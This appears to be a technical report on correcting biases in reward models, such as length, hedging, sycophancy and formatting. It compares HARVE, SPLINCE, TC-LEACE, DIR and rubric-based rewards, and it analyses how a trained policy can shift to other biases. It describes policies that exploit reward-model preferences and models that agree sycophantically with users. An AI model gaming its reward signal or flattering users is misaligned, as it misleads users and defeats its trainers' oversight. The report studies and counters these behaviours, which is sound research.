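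They measured the biases with 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the flawed response keeps the length and structure of the good one but contains one defect, such as an invented citation, a missing part of a legal test, or the removal of justified caveats. A 3-billion-parameter GRM reward model preferred the good response in only 21% of those pairs, which fits the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in other models.

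HARVE has four steps:

1. Find the three or four kinds of defect on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each kind, keep only the training pairs where the model prefers the flawed response. Average the differences in last-layer activation, flawed minus good, and scale the result to length one.
3. Compute perpendicular unit vectors $U$ that span these directions, dropping any redundant ones.
4. Replace the reward head $w$ with $w - \alpha\,UU^\top w$.

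As with a single direction, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the good and flawed responses in the selected pairs equal average scores, and a higher value reverses the bias. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, so every repaired head penalises these directions instead of ignoring them. The penalty is reasonable here because each direction runs from a good response to a worse one.

Selecting only the pairs that the model gets wrong guarantees that the head favours the resulting direction. The average cosine between head and direction rose from −0.05 with all pairs to 0.24 with the selected ones. The selection would produce an increase even if the model's mistakes were random, though Liu and colleagues take the increase as evidence that the selected pairs isolate the bias better. Some of the directions were also computed from only three pairs.

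The edit still worked well on new pairs. For the targeted defects, the share of pairs in which the good response scored higher rose from 62.3% to 86.2%, averaged over the eight models. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general preference data, reached 69.6%. For the other defects, accuracy rose by an average of one point. It fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points in three models, according to the detailed results, although Liu and colleagues write that it improved in all eight.

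The evidence on general ability is weaker. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose from 56.4% to 61.7%, but one model, RM-Mistral, accounted for about half of the total gain. The wrong response has the richer style in every Hard pair, so a reward model that had started to penalize rich style would also do well. Accuracy on the Easy and Normal splits would reveal such an overcorrection. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when choosing the strength of each edit.

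HARVE adds no computation to scoring and needs only 157 pairs to find the directions and 79 to choose the strength. But lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers, and law students reviewed every pair.

It is less clear that the biases need several directions. Liu and colleagues split each direction into a part along a general style direction and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted defects by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking has several dimensions. However, any vector can be split into two parts, and removing one part leaves whatever reward the head gives to the other. A better test would compare removing the full set of directions with removing a single averaged one.

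### Preserving a wanted signal

If a bias and a wanted signal overlap only partly, a projection can remove one and keep the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to LEACE. Let $x$ be the activation, $z$ the unwanted feature and $y$ the wanted label. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the matrix $P$ that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, subject to

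$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}.$$

The first condition is linear erasure. The second leaves the covariance between the activation and the wanted label unchanged, so with a fixed linear reward head and a binary label such as correctness, the average score gap between correct and incorrect answers stays the same.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the difference. The unwanted feature lies along (1, 0), each coordinate has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and the reward head is (1, 1). Suppose correctness shifts the average activation along (1, 1).

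| Edit | Edited activation | Mean squared change | Average reward for correctness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | $(0, x_2)$ | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | $(x_2/2, x_2)$ | 1.5 | 75% |
| SPLINCE | $(x_2, x_2)$ | 2 | 100% |

SPLINCE works less well the closer the two signals are to parallel. If correctness shifted the activation along (1, 0.1), SPLINCE would have to map $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(10x_2, x_2)$, multiplying any noise in the second coordinate by ten. With thousands of dimensions, such noise could drown out other useful information. If the two signals are exactly parallel, no matrix meets both conditions, so SPLINCE could not help in the toy example of agreement at the start of the report, where the activations hold no separate sign of correctness.

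Holstege and colleagues also prove that these three edits, which all remove the same direction, lead to identical predictions if the developer then refits the linear head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE is therefore useful mainly when the head stays fixed, as it does when a developer repairs a finished reward model.

The most relevant experiment edited the last layer of three Llama language models. Each prompt mentioned a profession, which had a stereotype score for how male its stereotype was and a factual score for how male it was by definition (as in "waiter" versus "waitress"). The researchers erased the stereotype score and tried to preserve the factual one. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when one score rises by one unit and the other stays fixed, so a value of 1 means no effect.

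| Model | Score | No edit | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

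SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in all three models, but the signal ended up above its original value in the two Llama 2 models and below it in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE can distort activations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

Pont and Garth trained a transformation of the activations to reduce the overlap between the unwanted concept and the task, then applied existing erasers. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of concept and task label by an average of 21.9 points, at similar levels of leakage. A fixed reward head may not suit the transformed activations, so a developer might have to refit it.

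### Erasing within each class

Every edit in the table pushed the effect of the stereotype below 1, so among professions with the same factual score, a more male stereotype now made "he" slightly less likely. The edits removed the overall association with the stereotype but created this small bias in the opposite direction.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that something like this must happen whenever the wanted label and the unwanted feature are associated. Suppose a reward model's activation is (x, y), with x = 1 for a correct response and y = 1 for a long one. Half the responses are long, and 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones are correct. The average activation is (0.8, 1) for long responses and (0.2, 0) for short ones, so the difference of means is (0.6, 1). Any projection that removes this direction leaves only multiples of x − 0.6y.

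| Response | Share of responses | Activation | After overall erasure: x − 0.6y | After erasure within classes: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Correct, short | 10% | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect, long | 10% | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Incorrect, short | 40% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| **Average, long** | | | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Average, short** | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After overall erasure, long and short responses have the same average score, as the theorem behind LEACE guarantees. But among correct responses, a long one now scores 0.6 less than a short one, and the gap is the same among incorrect responses. The projection would thus give a length bias to a reward head that used only x and previously had none.

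The general formula shows where the extra bias comes from. Let $q$ be the share of correct responses, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average activations of correct and incorrect responses, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares of each that are long. If $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the covariances between activation and length within the two classes, then

$$\Sigma_{xz} = q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

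The last term is nonzero only because correct responses are more often long. Overall erasure sets the sum to zero. If the edited activations still separate correct from incorrect responses, the last term is not zero, so the covariances within the classes must cancel it. This always happens with SPLINCE, which preserves $\mu_1-\mu_0$ by design.

He and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to $c_1$ and $c_0$ instead of $\Sigma_{xz}$, a method they call TC-LEACE. With two classes, it removes at most two directions. Long responses still score higher on average afterward, but only because more of them are correct. This is usually the desired result for a reward model, since length should not affect the score when quality is fixed.

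Good contrast pairs achieve much the same thing as erasing within classes. Fein and colleagues compared verbose and concise versions of correct solutions, so correctness could not influence their length direction. Erasing within classes matters more when a developer has to use ordinary responses, such as the longest and shortest answers to AlpacaEval prompts. For agreement with the user, it would keep correctness from influencing the direction, but it would still remove the reward for agreeing with users who are right.

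The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted feature was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. He and colleagues erased the tube from an image model's embeddings and trained new classifiers on the edited embeddings. They then measured how well a separate classifier could still detect the tube when given the diagnosis.

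| Measure (AUC) | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE did about a quarter as much damage to the task as LEACE and hid the tube about equally well from a classifier that knew the diagnosis. After either method, nonlinear classifiers could still recover a lot of information about the tube. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, TC-LEACE helped only where the attributes were strongly associated, and the average benefit over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method also needs enough examples of every combination of attributes. Only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction well in 768 dimensions. Nobody has yet reported a test on a reward model.

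### Penalising the bias during training

The nonlinear erasers described earlier change activations after training. A developer who is willing to retrain can instead discourage the reward model from encoding the feature in the first place. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, do this with a method called DIR. Each training pair $i$ gets a label $b_i$ for the feature, such as whether the preferred response is longer. A small neural network $q$ learns to predict this label from $\Delta h_i$, the difference between the two responses' last-layer activations. The reward model then minimises

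$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch. The term in brackets is large when the network gives a pair's own label a higher probability than the labels of other pairs, which means that the activations reveal the feature. (Li and colleagues print this term with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would encourage the model to reveal the feature.)

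If $q$ is accurate, the penalty is an upper bound on the information about the feature in the activations, and therefore in the score, whether or not the dependence is linear. A weak network can underestimate that information, as happened when neural networks missed gender information that a support vector machine could detect. The results of He and colleagues are also relevant, because if longer responses really are better more often, a score that is completely independent of length has to penalise length among equally good responses. The constant $\lambda$ controls how far training pushes the score towards that independence.

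Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. They then used the reward model to train a chat model, which averaged 66.2 over nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8 for the baseline and 63.9 for the best rival reward model. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline came from one set of trivia questions. The average response shrank from 754 tokens to 679.

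The DIR experiment on sycophancy added "Yes, you are right." to some training responses, more often to the preferred ones. In one setting, 40% of the data was contaminated, with the phrase in the preferred response 70% of the time. On test pairs with the phrase added to the worse response, the ordinary reward model was right 82.6% of the time and the DIR model 88.6%. This does not show that DIR would preserve the reward for justified agreement, because a stock phrase is much easier to separate from quality than real agreement is.

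The formatting results were the clearest. Li and colleagues added a small number of training pairs that falsely marked bold or list formatting as better. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on three subsets of RewardBench and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth. Deleting the false pairs from the training data also removed the bias, but accuracy was lower than with DIR on all four subsets.

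Penalising two biases at once made each repair somewhat weaker. In the same 40% setting, adding a length penalty to the sycophancy penalty lowered accuracy on the flattering pairs from 88.6% to 84.4%. On RM-Bench, the combined model was still more accurate than the ordinary one on the Hard split (46.9% against 39.9%) and the Normal split (75.1% against 72.8%), though one point less accurate on the Easy split. The gain on Normal pairs, where the styles match, suggests that the model's judgement of quality did not suffer.

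### Building the reward from named criteria

A more thorough change is to replace the single learned score with a sum of scores for named behaviours. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. In their experiments they used 89 of these, mostly those that varied enough between responses. The reward is

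$$r(x, y) = \sum_k \beta_k\, s_k(x, y),$$

where a judge model gives the score $s_k$ for each criterion. To set the initial weights $\beta_k$, they had a model rank responses according to the constitution and fitted the weights to its rankings.

A developer can then look up the weight on sycophancy. It was positive for rankings from Gemma 3 12B, close to zero for those from Qwen3 14B and negative for those from GPT-OSS 20B, although the constitution tells all three models to avoid sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues made the weight more negative, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned each model on those responses. The models' ratings of a text then depended less on whether the user liked or disliked it. The models were trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to feedback about arguments.

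To score sycophancy, the judge obtains a second response to the same prompt without the user's opinion. It gives a high score only if the model's judgement differs between the two responses, so a model that would have agreed anyway is not penalised. But a model that would be wrong by itself and accepts a correct suggestion also changes its judgement. The penalty could therefore still discourage models from accepting correct suggestions, depending on whether the judge treats a suggestion as an opinion or as evidence.

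Scoring responses on named criteria can also keep a bias out of the reward. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the chat models, while the rubric-based reward passed on little. Its criteria could measure whether a response treated men and women differently but not which group it favoured, so the reward could not directly learn the stereotype.

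With this approach, training can still exploit a behaviour that the list of criteria leaves out, and the judge's grading errors let some sycophantic responses through even with a large penalty. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable as the weights changed, though some fine-tuned models did worse than the originals. Because the chat models learned from a fixed set of responses, the experiments do not show how the reward would hold up under reinforcement learning.

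### Choosing between the repairs

The first three repairs below are the easiest to try because they do not change the reward model's other weights. None of the five experiments measured both how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong and how often it accepts a correct suggestion, so none shows that a repair can separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement.

| Repair | Labels needed | Retraining | Evidence that wanted behaviour survived |
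|---|---|---|---|
| HARVE | 236 pairs of good and flawed responses | None | Accuracy on other defects rose by one point on average; RM-Bench test covered only Hard pairs |
| SPLINCE | The unwanted feature and the wanted label for each example | None | Kept more factual gender information than LEACE in three language models; no test on reward models |
| TC-LEACE | The same two labels, with enough examples of every combination | None to fit the eraser; the tests used newly trained classifiers | Avoided about three quarters of LEACE's damage on X-rays; little benefit when the labels were weakly associated |
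| DIR | A bias label for every preference pair | Full retraining of the reward model | Accuracy rose on Normal RM-Bench pairs and on three of four RewardBench subsets |
| Rubric-based reward | Written criteria, a judge's scores and rankings of responses | A new reward, then fine-tuning of the chat model | Knowledge and instruction following broadly stable; no test under reinforcement learning |

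## Checking that the bias has not moved once a policy is trained

A developer usually tests a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution. During training, the chat model, or policy, shifts towards responses that the repaired reward model scores highly, so its responses come to differ from the ones tested. These new responses form the policy-induced distribution. A repair can pass every test on the audit distribution and still leave the trained model with more of some other bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

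### Removing a bias on the audit distribution

Their argument starts from a list of measurable features $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$, such as length and stated confidence. The linear reliance of a score $r$ on these features is the vector of coefficients in its best least-squares fit on the audit distribution:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi\Phi^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r].$$

In this fit, $g_i$ is the change in score when feature $i$ rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The simplest repair subtracts that contribution:

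$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x, y).$$

Removing the direction for feature $i$ sets the reward model's reliance on that feature to exactly zero on the audit distribution and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A developer who then tests for feature $i$ on the same responses will always find that the repair worked.

Projecting out a direction differs slightly from removing a measured feature. It removes part of an activation, so it may leave some reliance on the feature or change the other coefficients. Lamparth and colleagues include it in their analysis because it is also meant to reduce reliance on one feature.

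### Why the trained model can still shift

Suppose a reward model's score is length plus confidence plus quality, and only quality matters. Each feature is in standard deviations from the starting model's average. The repair removes length from the score. If the features are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in the starting model's responses, and the score gives them weights $c$, the best attainable policy has average features

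$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi] = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rewarding one feature therefore also moves every feature correlated with it.

Let the starting model's longer responses be less confident (a correlation of −0.5), because hedging takes words, and somewhat better (0.3). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model's averages are:

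| Feature | Trained on the original score | Trained on the repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The original reward for length favoured long, hedged responses, which partly offset the reward for confidence. Without the length reward, confidence rises further and quality no longer gains from length. The repaired score gives length no weight, but responses end up slightly shorter than the starting model's because length is correlated with the two features it does reward.

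The score in this example is linear, so its reliance on length is the same on any set of responses. If the score is curved, its reliance can change with the responses. Suppose length contributes $-\ell^2$, which is highest at the audit average, and lengths in the audit distribution are normal with a standard deviation of one. The linear reliance on the audit distribution is zero. Among responses that are one standard deviation shorter on average, it is 2, so the score favours longer responses. In their work on length, Zhao and colleagues showed that actual reward models can have such curves.

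### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained on the repaired score with one trained on the original score. They measure the change in average true reward and check whether the average of any other spurious feature has changed.

| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
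| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition counts a change in either direction, so a repair for length bias that also reduced sycophancy would be a success with side effects. The sign of each change matters as much as its presence, because few developers would object to a reduction in sycophancy.

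Overcorrection can happen because the edit is too strong or because the feature carried useful information. To tell which, a developer can repeat the training with weaker versions of the edit. If one of them beats the original score, the full edit was too strong. If none does, the edit probably removed something useful.

The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution the developer used to build the repair. In a simulation with a curved score, Lamparth and colleagues moved the audit average of the targeted feature by 1.5 standard deviations and changed nothing else. The same method then lowered the true reward by 0.10 instead of raising it by 0.14.

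### What audit scores can and cannot establish

Their first theorem states that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can always distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed responses, correlations and any combination of them.

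The proof holds the reward model, the repair and the audit distribution fixed, and varies only the starting model. The earlier example can illustrate it, with features that are independent in the audit distribution but correlated in the starting models' responses:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
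| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Every audit score is the same in all five rows, because nothing about the audit distribution has changed. Average length after training also falls by exactly one standard deviation in every row, so checking the targeted feature again would not help. (The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the second and third rows have −0.5. The second spurious feature then falls, which the definition also counts as a change.)

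The proof applies only when the audit responses come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate the trained model's averages by weighting each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The estimate is poor when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

Despite the theorem, audit scores can help a developer choose between reward models, though they can't confirm that a particular repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance under reinforcement learning.

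The second theorem states that the outcome can be determined by also using the two policy-induced distributions, before and after the repair, and tracking the other spurious features on them. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in average true reward and average features between those two distributions. The theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, since it needs only the models before and after the repair.

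Both theorems assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the reward minus the drift penalty. They also require that scores and features are bounded on the starting model's responses, and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of real text. A very short response, for example, has no room for many exclamation marks.

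The second theorem also requires the true reward and a list of the spurious features, and preference data cannot fully determine either. A feature that is partly informative, as length often is, counts as relevant rather than spurious, so the classification does not cover any shift towards it.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, and trained four models with different random seeds at each $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

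| Measure | Before this training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
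| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| Right answers abandoned after an objection | 0.65 | 0.58 [0.52, 0.64] | 0.65 [0.59, 0.70] | 0.60 [0.54, 0.66] |

With the penalty at $\lambda = 8$, the model was more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not fall, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

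Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to give lower scores, and so shifted optimisation from length to confidence. This is plausible, but accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by 4, so the loss of accuracy accounts for most of the worse calibration. They did not test whether the reward model influenced confidence more after the penalty, and they measured confidence on TriviaQA questions, not on the kind of prompts used in training. The penalty may have damaged accuracy directly, with the rise in confidence as a smaller side effect.

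Training without a penalty lengthened responses by 12 tokens, and a penalty strength of $\lambda = 4$ was enough to cancel that increase. At that strength, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to be clear with four seeds. Raising the strength to $\lambda = 8$ did clear harm, making responses 22 tokens shorter than before training.

Unlike erasing a direction, a length penalty favours shorter responses regardless of the reward model's original bias. The experiment therefore shows that substitution can happen, but not how often erasure causes it. It also used only one chat model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

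Other evidence suggests that length is often linked to other biases, though not always in the same direction, so a developer cannot assume which way a second bias will move. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight chat models to people describing personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore make endorsement more common. By contrast, *Adversarial Reward Auditing* found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for verbosity also became more sycophantic.

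### Re-evaluating published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also applied their classification to the earlier best-of-64 comparison of length calibration and projection. Calibration had almost eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length but left or created correlations within prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against responses chosen by the unrepaired reward model, so 50% means no change.

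| Reward model | After calibration (%) | After projection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Calibration passed its pooled audit, but it made the selected responses significantly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. Projection improved them for four of the five. Most of the differences are small, and the win rate does not fully remove the effect of length. In an earlier test cited by Lamparth and colleagues, a model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length it was told to write changed.

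Nobody measured the confidence or sycophancy of the selected responses, so even the four gains from projection can't be classified as clean successes, and the losses could be either overcorrection or substitution. Best-of-N selection is also only a rough stand-in for reinforcement learning, since it always takes the top-scoring response.

The same measurements are missing for other published repairs. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 repairs, including these two. For five, at least one test showed a fall in their measure of true reward. For another twelve, gains were reported without tracking enough other features. For the remaining thirteen, the repair's effect on true reward after training or selection was not isolated. No one measured confidence in the resulting responses for any of the 30. The published results therefore can't show that the repairs worked without side effects, though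 this does not mean that the repairs failed.

### Why reward scale matters

As with the position and hedging directions, a repair that shrinks the scores can weaken reinforcement learning even if it barely changes the rankings. The best attainable policy depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through their ratio $r/\beta$, so halving the scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from one Skywork model, the average score gap shrank. If all score differences shrank by the same factor, training would act as if the drift penalty were nearly four times as strong. The trained model could then show less of every bias because training had changed it less.

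A repair can also increase the scale of the scores if the removed feature was partly cancelling the others. In a linear example by Lamparth and colleagues, removing one feature raised the standard deviation by about 26%.

Rescaling the repaired scores to their original standard deviation amplifies the remaining biases. Suppose length contributes 3 to the variance of the scores, an independent preference for confidence contributes 1, and nothing else affects them. Removing length halves the standard deviation, from 2 to 1. Rescaling then doubles the weight on confidence, so a policy trained with the same drift penalty becomes more confident, even though confidence and length are unrelated. Training code that standardises the scores can rescale them automatically, so it is worth comparing the repaired scores with and without rescaling.

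### A checklist for a repaired reward model

These steps adapt the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues to a reward model with one direction removed. Starting with best-of-N selection takes the least compute, because the original and repaired reward models can score the same candidates.

1. Choose at least two starting models from different families. The first theorem shows that the same repair can help one and harm another.
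2. Use the original and repaired reward models to select or train responses from each starting model, with the same prompts and settings. For reinforcement learning, use several random seeds.
3. Measure correctness independently of the reward model. Include free-form questions as well as multiple-choice ones, since only the free-form questions revealed the damage in the length-penalty experiment.
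4. Measure the change in length, stated confidence and sycophancy, with confidence intervals. For sycophancy, test users who are wrong and users who are right separately. Formatting, hedging and refusals are worth adding if they are easy to measure.
5. Report the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the repair. If it changes, repeat the comparison with rescaled scores or an adjusted drift penalty.
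6. If correctness does not improve, try partial erasure, for example at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
7. Estimate the direction again from a different source of examples and repeat the comparison. If the outcome changes, the repair depends on the data used to find the direction.

With enough responses, even a trivial change in confidence will be statistically significant, but a developer who compares only a few training runs may miss a serious one. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a change would matter. Testing many features also makes false alarms more likely, which Lamparth and colleagues accept in order to miss fewer substitutions.

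### What the checklist can miss

The checklist covers only the features that a developer measures, and reward models can favour features that few people would think to include. An audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that the reward model used in the length-penalty experiment scored 10 of 17 candidate features favourably even though a judge model disfavoured them, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Searching for such features can extend the list, but no finite list can rule out that the bias has moved to a feature that isn't on it.

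The classification also relies on averages, which can hide opposite changes. Suppose a model's stated confidence rises by 10 points on questions it gets wrong and falls by 10 points on an equal number that it gets right. Average confidence stays the same, but confidence now predicts correctness less well. Separate results for right and wrong answers, or an AUC like the one in the length-penalty experiment, would show this change.
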